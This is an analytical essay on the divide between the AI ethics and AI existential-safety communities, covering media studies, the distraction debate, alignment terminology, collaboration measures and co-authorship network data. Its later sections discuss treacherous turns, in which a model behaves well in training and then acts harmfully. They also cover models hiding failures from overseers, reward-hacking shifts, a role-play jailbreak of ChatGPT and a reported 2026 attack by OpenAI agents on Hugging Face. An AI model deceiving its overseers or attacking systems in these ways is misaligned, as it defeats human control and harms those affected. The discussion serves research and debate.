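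This shows that coverage became more alarmed, but not which risks caused the alarm. Journalists also referred more often to "AI risks" without saying which ones. The phrase could mean biased hiring software or human extinction, so counting its uses cannot show whether coverage of one displaced coverage of the other.

In the Swedish study *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), coders sorted newspaper articles by whether they argued mainly about short-term risk, long-term risk or neither. After ChatGPT appeared, articles on short-term risk increased most and those on long-term risk only modestly, the opposite of what we would expect if talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms. The study covers only one country's press, and most of the articles made no central argument about risk.

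The largest count covers 27 countries. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to pick out 16,312 that reported negative effects of AI and to classify those effects. An article could fall into several categories:

| Subject | Share of articles |
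|---|---|
| Economic risks, such as lost jobs | about 25.3% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risks | 7.24% |

Existential risk was therefore far from dominating the news, even though the researchers defined it broadly enough to include wars resulting from a loss of control of AI. The figures are approximate because the language model put about 15% of a test sample into plainly wrong categories, and articles behind paywalls were missing.

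Coverage also varied with outlets' politics. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of these articles and left-leaning ones in 6.8%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a six-country study by the same researchers, found that right-leaning American outlets gave most prominence to malicious uses of AI, and left-leaning ones to socioeconomic and environmental harm. Editors who neglect bias may do so for reasons unrelated to extinction.

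Neither the 27-country total nor the Swedish trend can show what newspapers would have published if the pause letter had never appeared. Suppose an outlet ran 100 stories about AI in 2022, 10 of them on bias, and 300 in 2023, 20 of them on bias. Its coverage of bias doubled, but bias fell from 10% of its AI stories to under 7%. Someone who thinks readers notice the number of stories will see no distraction, but someone who thinks the share matters might. The second person would still have to show that the share fell because of stories about extinction, rather than stories about homework or stock prices.

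### Policy and money

The claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is more plausible for legislators than for the public, because a parliament can pass only so many laws in a year. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made the claim about lawmaking in Scientific American, where they accused AI companies of using pseudoscientific reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

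Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the claim out as a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards the future.
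- It leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, and warnings of extinction multiplied over the same period. Swoboda and colleagues think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT prompted both than that the warnings drove the investment. More investment could also pay for work on both present harms and extinction risks.

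The same reasoning weakens some of their own evidence. They note that Google searches about AI ethics held steady or grew as existential risk became prominent. But if ChatGPT increased interest in every aspect of AI, searches about bias might have risen even if talk of extinction made the increase smaller. Much of this evidence comes from one 2023 online analysis, whose author considered each piece weak alone and compelling only in combination.

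Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. He feared the vetoed bill would burden the state's AI companies and objected that it overlooked smaller models that might be just as disruptive. The Biden administration's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These cases show that politicians could hear a lot about extinction and still act on present harms. They do not show how much more the same politicians might have done without that talk. Counts of bills or hearings before and after 2023 could help answer that, but none were found.

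The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with topics related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally take up global dangers, just as climate summits focus more on warming than on air pollution. That explains the agenda reasonably well, but it still left only one of the four roundtables for problems such as biased software.

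Swoboda and colleagues accept that some choices conflict. Someone worried about bias might want companies to clean up their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this achieves little. Other measures, such as independent audits, serve both purposes, so a legislator who requires them doesn't have to choose between the two communities. An essay in Time argued that audits had already exposed bias in face recognition and could also catch systems that subvert human control.

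Their conclusion that the distraction claim is largely unsupported is a fair judgement of the evidence critics have offered, but it does not prove that no distraction has occurred. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and has an obvious interest in the answer.

The claim about money is harder still to test. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, record the complaint that the safety community has been better at recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into influential positions. They add that some on the safety side deny any imbalance. To show that AI safety diverts funding from AI ethics, critics would need to find money that would otherwise have gone to AI ethics. Even a very large safety budget would not show this, because an effective altruist who stopped funding AI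 safety might give the money to malaria prevention instead.

### What this means for a joined account

Christian discussed both kinds of harm together, whereas Hoes and Gilardi presented them separately. None of the experiments described here tested an account that combines the two. No replication of Hoes and Gilardi's result was found, though one may exist.

In their Study 1, headlines about extinction also made people think AI more capable of immediate harm, so Christian's last chapters might leave readers more worried about COMPAS. But a factor analysis, which looks for answers that vary together, showed that people's ratings of existential and immediate risks formed separate groups. Christian asks readers to treat as one problem what most people apparently see as two, and nobody knows how many of them he persuades. The article also does not estimate whether headlines about present harms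 increase fear of extinction, as the legitimation claim predicts they would.

A direct test would need at least four groups of participants. One would read about COMPAS, another about a machine that resists being switched off, a third about both as separate subjects, and a fourth about both as a single problem. The last two groups would read the same cases, so any difference between them would come from whether the cases were presented as one problem or two. Participants could then divide a fixed sum of money between a charity that audits court software and one that studies loss of control. They would have to give less to one in order to give more to the other, whereas they could rate both concerns as equally important.

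Authors and interviewers already face such choices because books and podcasts have limited length. Christian devoted a third of his book to AI ethics, but Wiblin and Harris devoted almost none of their interview with him to the subject.

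## The existential-risk objection that joining the subjects weakens the warning

AI ethics scholars worry that joining the subjects makes catastrophe sound too credible. Some writers on existential risk have the opposite worry, that it makes catastrophe sound like one more complaint about chatbots. This dilution claim combines three fears:

- The word "alignment" could come to mean making software polite.
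- Readers could assume that the methods used to fix present systems will also control far more powerful ones.
- People who dislike the politics of disputes about bias could come to dislike the warning about extinction too.

Any of these fears could come true without the others. A reader might know exactly what "alignment" means and still trust present methods too much. The people who have expressed these fears were mostly writing about companies or about each other, not about Christian. The closest complaint about his book came from McCluskey, who could not tell how serious Christian thought the threat was.

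### Christiano's worry about inoffensive chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and users were soon arguing about what it refused to discuss. That December, Paul Christiano warned in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* that such arguments could damage the case for preventing catastrophe. Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center at the time and had led early work on training language models with human judgements, the method OpenAI used to shape ChatGPT's behaviour.

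Christiano defined alignment as the technical problem of building systems that try to do what their designers want. A designer who has solved it can decide whether a chatbot writes about sex or gives opinions on current politics. Customers can choose among the resulting chatbots, and legislators can restrict them. As an alignment researcher, Christiano took no side in those decisions. He wanted to push for only one, that developers should not deploy a system with a significant risk of killing everyone. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10–20%.

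When a company uses alignment methods to make a chatbot extremely cautious and presents the result as a success, users who find the chatbot irritating may conclude that alignment means "making AI systems inoffensive". If researchers later ask a developer to hold back a dangerous system, those users may see the request as more fussiness.

Commenters on the post offered some evidence that this was already happening. One said Stability AI had delayed a new version of its image generator to retrain it without sexual pictures. Users were angry, and the commenter knew of someone who had bought an expensive machine just to train models independently. Another commenter thought alignment had turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics". Christiano replied that honesty and helpfulness were each a bigger part of the work on ChatGPT than political correctness. These anecdotes show that the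 confusion existed, even among readers of an alignment forum, but not how common it was.

Christiano thought that alignment experiments on present systems could help prevent a later takeover. He called these systems misaligned because they often do things their designers did not want. One reader complained that the title of his post suggested that alignment was separate from near-term concerns, when the post was about how companies use alignment. The reader wanted the two communities to collaborate more.

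Alignment is harder to separate from its uses when only a few companies can afford to build the best systems. Another commenter argued that alignment could then help those companies or their governments gain unprecedented power, so some anger at alignment itself might be reasonable. Christiano doubted that any method could make AI serve humanity as a whole without also letting a smaller group use it. He said that people who fear what AI will do for their political opponents should oppose AI development "rather than hoping that no one can control AI".

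LaCroix says that a system is always aligned for somebody, and he asks for whom. Christiano deliberately leaves this question out of his definition of alignment, because people who disagree about what a chatbot should say can still agree that it should not kill everyone.

### The search for a better word

Yudkowsky came to prefer the name "AI notkilleveryoneism", which nobody could mistake for a discussion of polite chatbots. MIRI (2023) used it on its website that March, but followed it with the word "alignment" in brackets. The name is clear, but it is hard to use seriously in a setting such as a parliamentary hearing, and few people adopted it.

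Meanwhile, the older terms "alignment" and "safety" have swapped connotations. *Alignment and safety, part one*, a post about the history of these terms, describes a researcher who says "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and adds that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. If this is typical, "alignment" has become a respectable name for improving products, while "safety" is still associated with extinction and has come to sound more alarming.

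People who worry about extinction do not all want the same correction either. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* predicts that humanity will destroy itself with misaligned AI, but still treats "safety" as too narrow a goal. It argues that preventing disaster is only one part of making AI produce the best long-term outcomes, and that people who focus on the word "safety" might lose sight of the rest.

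Reserving these words for extinction would cause a different misunderstanding. Someone in the discussion of *Don't call it AI alignment* imagines a company that calls its AI "safe", meaning only that it won't cause extinction, while it kills people every day. The public would rightly feel misled. An AI ethics scholar could make the same complaint about a company that calls a racist hiring program "aligned" because it does what its designers wanted.

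There is therefore fairly good evidence that the words have changed meaning, but "alignment" was already broad before outsiders used it. Christiano's own definition covers the polite chatbot, since its designers want it to be polite. The change doesn't necessarily weaken the warning, because people can understand "this machine might kill everyone" without knowing what "alignment" means. It matters more in a law, a grant application or a company's safety report, where a single word can determine what people have promised to do.

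### A warning that starts from extinction

Yudkowsky and the MIRI researcher Nate Soares gave their 2025 book an unambiguous title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if any company or group builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge remotely like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth will die". Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* quotes this thesis in full.

The thesis is about what would happen if developers used current techniques to build something much more capable, so present systems matter to the argument. But the thesis doesn't depend on whether those systems treat people fairly. A company could remove every trace of bias from its chatbot, and the thesis would still apply to its next project. Bias in court software at most illustrates how current techniques could fail.

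A book built around this sentence is hard to admire while ignoring the danger. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says that all that matters about a book with such a claim is whether the claim is correct. *Publishers Weekly* praised Christian's book without mentioning extinction. This contrast is the best support in the two books' reception for the claim that joining the subjects dilutes the warning. The comparison is imperfect because the public knew much more about AI in 2025 than in 2020, and a reviewer's silence about extinction does not show that Christian's other readers missed the danger.

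Stating the danger bluntly also risks losing people who find it unbelievable. The book's website has a page headed *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, and the book's title strongly suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares think it is not. The website also prints an endorsement from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He is sceptical that AI's current path will lead to extinction, but he allows that this may be a failure of imagination and wants people to consider the book's proposals seriously. His endorsement shows only that a blunt warning can gain support from someone who doubts it.

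Yudkowsky and Soares's book has also given opponents a clear target. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that AI safety has no standard argument or single text to answer, so they respond to the book. They were writing for Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an obvious stake in the answer. But their title identifies a real drawback of leaving out present cases. No one can check a prediction about superintelligence until somebody builds one, so a writer who omits these cases makes the story clearer but loses the evidence that a sceptic can verify, such as the records on COMPAS.

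### Whether the warning inherits the politics of bias

Kelsey Piper's Vox article *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (2022) joined the subjects deliberately. She wrote that the two communities often work on similar problems and that in some ways alignment is "just the problem of AI bias writ (terrifyingly) large". She thought present systems did limited harm because they had a poor model of the world and little connection to drones, factories and other levers of power, but other teams were working to change both.

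Piper thought the hostility between the groups was unnecessary. Climate researchers who study present heatwaves do not usually condemn colleagues who study the worst case for the end of the century. But cutting carbon dioxide emissions helps with both problems, because each tonne adds to this summer's heat and to the flooding of 2100. The comparison holds for only some AI remedies. Better tools for inspecting models might help with both fairness and control, but moving the word "nurse" to an equal distance from "he" and "she" does not make a planning machine easier to switch off.

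Piper's phrase could also obscure the difference between a program that only scores people and an agent that acts. The two limits she describes in present systems address this difference, but a reader who remembers only that alignment is bias on a larger scale would miss it.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, wrote a reply to Christiano that makes the political case for joining. He agreed that offended users might turn against alignment, but thought the greater danger of a backlash came from safety researchers who ignored present problems. He gave three reasons for working on them:

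- Harm from biased systems, unemployment and AI weapons matters even if nobody goes extinct.
- The tools and laws that deal with it could be useful later. Rules on discriminatory software, for example, might create a bureaucracy that also slows the release of dangerous systems.
- Safety researchers need allies, and people who work on present harms had told Casper that the community's dismissive attitude made them hesitate to get involved.

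Casper called the danger of neglecting present problems "empirically, overwhelmingly clear", a much stronger claim than his evidence supports. He cited negative press and several conversations over the previous few months.

He also said that being more popular had almost no downside. A commenter disagreed, because popularity with one group can reduce popularity with another. The commenter wrote that the people who build AI regard most of those who work on near-term safety as "annoying scolds and culture warriors", so safety researchers who want to influence builders should keep their distance from that group. This commenter was hostile to AI ethics in general and thought concerns about bias were intellectually weak. Even so, the disagreement shows that the value of a broad coalition depends on who will decide what happens. It is probably worth some irritation among engineers if legislators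 will decide, but may not be if a few engineers will.

Scott Aaronson, in *Reform AI Alignment*, found this disagreement within the safety community. The branch he calls Orthodox tends to believe that a few elite engineers will save or destroy humanity within a decade or two, and that climate change and the future of American democracy hardly matter in comparison. An Orthodox reader therefore has far more reason to care what a chief engineer thinks of alignment than what the public thinks. Aaronson thought that a large fraction of safety researchers in universities and companies belonged to a newer Reform branch.

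The quarrel is partly about the credibility of the people involved. Anyone who supports measures against extinction implicitly grants that Yudkowsky was right about something important and that Gebru was wrong, and this affects how seriously others take both of them on everything else. A safety advocate can reduce the friction by asking for work on extinction without saying that it should replace work on bias, but that will not satisfy a scholar who considers extinction a fantasy and does not want to share a platform with people who warn of it.

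If joining the subjects had made the warning as partisan as the debate over bias, Republicans should reject it more often than Democrats. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, and the answers of Democrats, Republicans and independents differed by at most six percentage points. In a 27-country count by Allaham and colleagues, right-leaning newspapers mentioned existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones. Neither result supports the fear that the warning has become partisan, at least among the general public up to 2024. Engineers and investors may be different. According to *Alignment and safety, part one*, accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, think safety researchers are the same people as AI ethicists, while the ethicists think safety researchers are the same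 people as the accelerationists.

### Practising on present models

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra made the most detailed argument that the risk of catastrophe is a reason to work on present systems. She worked at Open Philanthropy but was writing for herself. Her example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. It had learned a great deal about illness and treatment, and could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to imitate a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could.

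She saw this as a small version of the long-term problem, in which people will have to supervise systems that know more than they do. She proposed practising with a method she called "sandwiching":

1. Researchers choose a task at which a model outdoes one group of people but not another. In medicine, the model might know more than laypeople and less than doctors.
2. The laypeople train the model with whatever tools the researchers can devise, but without any information from the doctors.
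3. The doctors then judge whether the model's advice is as good as it would be if they had trained it themselves.

Suppose laypeople can pick the better of two pieces of advice 60% of the time and doctors 90% of the time. A tool that raises the laypeople to 85% closes five-sixths of the gap. Cotra saw no particular reason why similar tools, if they worked in many subjects, should fail as soon as a model became slightly better than the best experts.

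The commenters found several weaknesses. One compared the model to a lawyer drafting a contract for a business owner who knows no law and so cannot tell whether it does what she wants, a problem people have had for centuries without finding a good solution. The same commenter expected researchers who relied on human feedback to end up with systems that merely look good to their supervisors. Cotra agreed this was a major problem, but thought trying to solve it on current models could lead to new ideas.

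Another commenter doubted that medical advice was a good rehearsal, because people mostly agree about what makes it good but disagree about ethics. Someone else argued that the disputed questions matter least for survival, because a machine that worries about how much income people should give to charity is already unlikely to wipe them out. The commenter said the values that would prevent a catastrophe, such as not giving a user a heart attack so that he falls on the approval button, are so obvious that nobody thinks of them as moral questions.

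That argument separates the safety community's main concern from COMPAS more sharply than Christiano's does. If catastrophe depends only on values that everyone shares, how well a system resolves the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe has no effect on how likely it is to kill anyone.

In response to the suggestion that researchers should concentrate on stopping models from using racist slurs or telling lies, Cotra said she wanted more of this work too but found it somewhat less exciting for reducing long-run risk. She argued for studying present systems, which is different from studying present injustice. She could therefore endorse the research on the backflipping robot in the last part of Christian's book without relying on most of the first part.

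She also acknowledged that work to make models more useful can produce impressive demonstrations, which attract investment in still more powerful models. She was less worried about this than many of her colleagues, but it reduced her enthusiasm.

### Whether present methods will work on stronger systems

The most serious objection to practice concerns what safety researchers call a treacherous turn. A model might behave well during training because it recognises that it is being trained, then cause catastrophic harm once it is free to act. Its good behaviour would therefore not show that the training had worked. Cotra admitted that her projects were not designed to find this. She expected smaller cases of treachery to come first, and hoped that researchers experienced with real models would notice and study them before the models became dangerous.

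Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture was more pessimistic in a December 2022 debate with Christiano, which Conjecture published. He thought developers were in a race to the bottom, alignment was hard in ways people are bad at dealing with, and little time remained. Of these reasons, only the difficulty of alignment casts doubt on the methods, because the race and the shortage of time could cause disaster even if a sound method existed.

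That month Scott Alexander, a writer sympathetic to these worries, used ChatGPT's failures on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to warn about control. If a user asked ChatGPT to pretend to be Yudkowsky, it would explain in his voice why what it was doing was wrong, and then do it anyway. Training had evidently taught it to talk about rules better than to follow them. Like Christian, Alexander connected a present system to a future danger, but his example was of poor control rather than unfairness.

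Researchers at Anthropic were more hopeful in a 2025 plan for early AGI systems. They thought the best evidence suggested that existing methods could align such systems adequately, "at least under ideal circumstances", and that success would not require a deep breakthrough. They also thought that ordinary attempts could plausibly fail, and that nobody was likely to understand the risk well enough in the short term to make reliable predictions from theory. This is an AI company's judgement about the first generation of very capable systems, and it has little bearing on a superintelligence.

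Some optimists go further and hope to use each aligned model to help align the next. How far this can go depends on how often a step fails and whether anyone notices. If each step has a 95% chance of success, ten steps in a row succeed about 60% of the time. If researchers catch and repair half the failures, the figure rises to about 78%. These calculations use invented rates and treat the steps as independent. A treacherous model would break that independence, because it could hide a failure from its overseers and pass it on.

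A reader commenting on Christiano's post asked how he would decide whether GPT-4 might kill everyone. Christiano said he would first test whether the model could take over if it tried, and he thought GPT-4 could not. For a model that could, he would ask the developers for evidence that it wouldn't try, and measure whether it ever made "abrupt shifts to novel reward-hacking behaviors". He would have more confidence in a model that reliably avoided such shifts.

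OpenAI's agents did something very like this when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident is a clear warning against assuming that a company that can make a chatbot polite can also keep its most capable agents within bounds. It doesn't show that present methods must fail, because the unreleased model behind most of the agents may not have had all the safety training a public product receives, and OpenAI might have prevented the attack with better training or containment.

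Whether a reader is wrong to trust present methods therefore depends on the method. Nobody proposes to control a superintelligence by adjusting the positions of gendered words, so a reader who expects that repair to scale has misunderstood it. But competent researchers disagree about how far training on human judgements will scale, and Christian was more hopeful than not. Readers who come away hopeful about reward learning may have understood his opinion correctly, and the chapters on bias may have little to do with their hope.

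### How to tell whether readers were misled

A reader who finishes a joined account and thinks catastrophe unlikely has not necessarily misunderstood anything. To find misunderstanding, researchers would have to ask about matters on which the account's author and its critics agree. The experiment proposed for the distraction claim, which presents the same cases as one problem or as two, could include questions such as these:

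| Fear | Question | Sign of dilution in the group that read the joined account |
|---|---|---|
| The word loses its meaning | If a chatbot never gives offence, has its developer solved the problem that could lead to extinction? | More people say yes |
| Readers trust present methods too much | Does removing bias from a hiring program make a more powerful system less likely to resist being switched off? | More people say yes |
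| The warning inherits the politics | Should the law stop companies from releasing systems that might escape human control? | Support differs more between left and right |

The joined account could divide readers politically without changing average support for the law. Suppose left-wing and right-wing readers are equally numerous, and 60% of the left and 50% of the right support the law after reading about the subjects separately. After reading the joined account, 70% of the left and 40% of the right support it. Overall support is 55% in both cases, but the law has become a partisan issue and may be harder to pass.

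We found no experiment of this kind. Outside an experiment, the clearest sign would be a legislator accepting a developer's argument that its chatbot's polite answers are evidence that its most powerful model is safe.

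## Whether researchers and institutions joined the two subjects

Several scholars proposed ways to bring the two communities together before Christian's book came out in October 2020. Their proposals do not depend on showing that biased court software and a runaway machine have the same fault. Other researchers have since measured how much the communities work together, and governments have decided whether one institution should handle both subjects.

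### Proposals for working together

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". He thought the dividing line should instead be between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who care about its effects on society. The second group could work together to persuade more AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, support technical research that makes both present and future systems safer, and back policies that address both.

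In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected and argued that researchers who work on one have good reasons to take the other seriously.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, wanted the communities to share a vocabulary for their disagreements. They thought that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" run together four separate choices about what to study:

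- **Capabilities:** present systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** effects on society now or far in the future.
- **Certainty:** problems that researchers understand well or more speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** harm on any scale or only the largest.

One of their examples shows how the labels mislead people. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. But Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. The two disagreed about whether working on the danger now was important and feasible, which the survey could not settle.

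The labels can also obscure whole subjects that belong to neither camp, such as the lasting effects of current systems. A program like COMPAS is simple and already in use, but the injustices it reinforces could affect inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such effects, and they placed most of their own work in this area.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed sharing policies instead. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. People who make such an agreement accept a rule without settling why it is right, as the countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. Stix and Maas thought this made sense when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. They suggested four areas for AI:

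- norms for publishing research that others could misuse
- international rules on military AI
- protection of public debate from disinformation
- limits on the use of AI to manipulate what people see and want

Two people could vote for the same law restricting manipulative software today for different reasons. One might support it because companies already use such software to exploit their customers, while the other might fear that a future government will use it to make its own values permanent.

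Stix and Maas acknowledged that an agreement of this kind could collapse when a new case exposes the disagreement beneath it. It could also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. They thought the worst result would be agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. They preferred concrete measures, such as requiring products to pass particular safety tests.

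Their case for unity relies partly on history. They argued that a public quarrel in 2003 damaged the nanotechnology community, while biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on standards for genetic engineering. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. These examples make it plausible that unity helps, but three chosen cases cannot show how often it does. The missile scientists also agreed on one concrete goal, which AI ethics and AI safety lack.

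Christian gives readers a theory of why fairness and alignment belong together but says little about what governments should do. Stix and Maas leave open whether he is right that the failures of present systems are small-scale evidence of the difficulties of aligning advanced ones. They also do not want the communities to merge, because they think a field benefits from variety.

Many of these proposals came from people at institutes that study catastrophe or the long-term future. Baum worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Prunkl at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Maas at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The circle was small. Stix and Maas thanked Baum, Prunkl, Whittlestone and Rohin Shah for comments on their paper, and Shah had reviewed Christian's book.

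The ideas reached readers on the ethics side. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarised Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper and called the divide artificial, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report Volume 4* (2021) included Stix and Maas's summary of their own work. An ethics organisation therefore thought the proposals worth circulating, but the summaries don't show how many of its readers accepted them.

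By 2024 the quarrel over the pause letter had made the subject more delicate. Bristow and colleagues did not name the people who had helped them and withheld some of their references, to keep attention on the conflict rather than individuals. They described the two camps as stereotypes that leave out many people, including security professionals, open-source developers and accelerationists. They also traced the dispute to a real disagreement about whether anyone will be able to build agents that nobody can control. People on the safety side generally expect that someone eventually will, while people on the ethics side think this is very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future.

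Bristow and colleagues suggested joint projects between the two sides, ways for the public to influence AI, and shared institutions with separate teams for separate concerns. They also wanted more "surprising validators", people who say openly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own. One of their examples of a joint project was a set of policy recommendations from the AI working group at the Institute for Advanced Study. Christian's profile lists this group, so his career, apart from anything he wrote, is an example of the cooperation they had in mind.

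Some ethics scholars completely reject bridging the two fields. Others would accept it if the safety side acknowledged that talk of extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. Bristow and colleagues believed that outright opponents were a minority, but they gave no count. They recommended testing disputed claims where possible, and two later studies tried to measure the divide between the fields.

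### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller examined 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for terms typical of each field and had a language model discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together.

They found that 83.1% of all links were within a group. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the groups counts only once in the total but is included in each group's figure. For every 100 links between the groups, these rates imply about 277 among safety authors and 214 among ethics authors, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1%, are within a group.

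The calculation comes out exactly only if everyone joined by a link belongs to one side or the other, but Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of the authors in the network as "mixed". The headline figure therefore seems to omit these authors or assign each of them to a side. Either way, it does not support their statement that over four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

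The two fields are still divided. If the same people had chosen partners without regard to field, only about half of these links would have been within a group. The "mixed" label is also broad. It would apply to an author whose papers contained nineteen safety terms and one ethics term, or to one who published a paper in each field without ever connecting them. Some terms are also hard to assign to either field. For example, the safety list includes "AI transparency" and the ethics list includes "transparency".

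Roytburg and Miller also measured how far apart authors were in the co-authorship network. Two people who have written a paper together are one step apart, and two people who share a co-author are at most two steps apart. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps, compared with the 21.5% expected if the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random across the same network.

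That gap is evidence of separation, but the comparison within each group makes it less striking:

| Pairs within | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, ethics authors were less likely to reach each other than safety authors were, so some of the distance between the fields comes from how loosely ethics authors are connected. By seven steps, the difference between same-group and cross-group pairs was no longer statistically significant.

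The claim that a few people hold the fields together also needs qualifying. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. With shuffled labels the figure was 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors have many co-authors. Roytburg and Miller called the connections extremely fragile because this 1% lost its whole share of the paths once they had removed the 100 best-connected authors, but the same thing happened in the shuffled network.

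Co-authorship is also a strict measure of contact. A safety researcher who cited dozens of FAccT papers would still look isolated if all her co-authors worked on safety. The study left out journals, preprints and safety forums such as LessWrong. Its data begin in 2020, the year Christian's book came out, so there is no earlier network to compare against to see whether joined accounts brought people together.

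### What the papers say about the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examined the content of researchers' papers rather than their co-authorships. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), they had argued that much safety research deals with practical problems in current systems, so people can contribute to it without fearing extinction. For the new study, they added papers from safety laboratories and researchers to the earlier review's collection, then compared the expanded collection with the proceedings of FAccT and AIES. The latest version of the study covers 3,555 papers.

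A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. One was for engagement, meaning how directly the paper discussed the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. The other was for integration, meaning how far it brought the concerns of both into a single framework. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 3 and 4 as high, which gave four categories:

| Category | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
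|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | About 96% | About 95% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 24 | 48 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 | 38 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 | 6 |

Of the papers, 95.4% were classed as disengagement. Of the rest, 72 were classed as coexistence, 59 as bridging and 32 as confrontation. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, for example by arguing that the focus on future threats obscures present harm. Safety papers more often placed the two sets of concerns side by side without discussing where they conflict.

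Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the dispute, but the scores can't show whether an omission was deliberate. An engineer who writes about image recognition may have no reason to mention a dispute between two research communities. Under the scoring rules, an ethics paper on learning from human feedback also got the lowest engagement score unless it discussed the safety community's positions, even if it shared a method with safety research. The study makes no comparison with other neighbouring fields, so readers can't tell whether 95.4% is unusually high.

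A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers referred to the other field at least once, but most of those papers mentioned it only in passing.

The model's scores are uncertain too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in the three rare categories. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations wherever the scores differed and changed their scores when they found an explanation convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures do not measure independent agreement because the model's explanations had influenced the revised scores.

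Errors among the disengaged papers could matter more. The check included only 100 of the nearly 3,400. Even if the model had classified all 100 correctly, it could still have misclassified up to 3% of the rest, or about 100 papers, which is more than all the bridging papers it found. The broad finding that few papers discuss the other field in depth still holds, but the exact number of bridging papers is uncertain.

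The fields meet in work on moral reasoning and reward modelling. About 31% of both bridging and confrontational papers dealt with moral reasoning as a way of reducing harm, compared with 10% of disengaged ones. Reward modelling appeared in 25% of bridging papers, 38% of confrontational ones and 10% of disengaged ones. The bridging papers used a safety method to address an ethical question, such as whose values a system should follow. The confrontational ones doubted that anyone could combine disputed values into a single target.

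Researchers who discuss the other field, whether to cooperate with it or attack it, mostly do so in connection with value alignment. The last part of Christian's book is therefore better supported as common ground than the comparison between courtrooms and catastrophe. Value alignment is also close to the subject of his abandoned tenth chapter, on people who want different things from one system.

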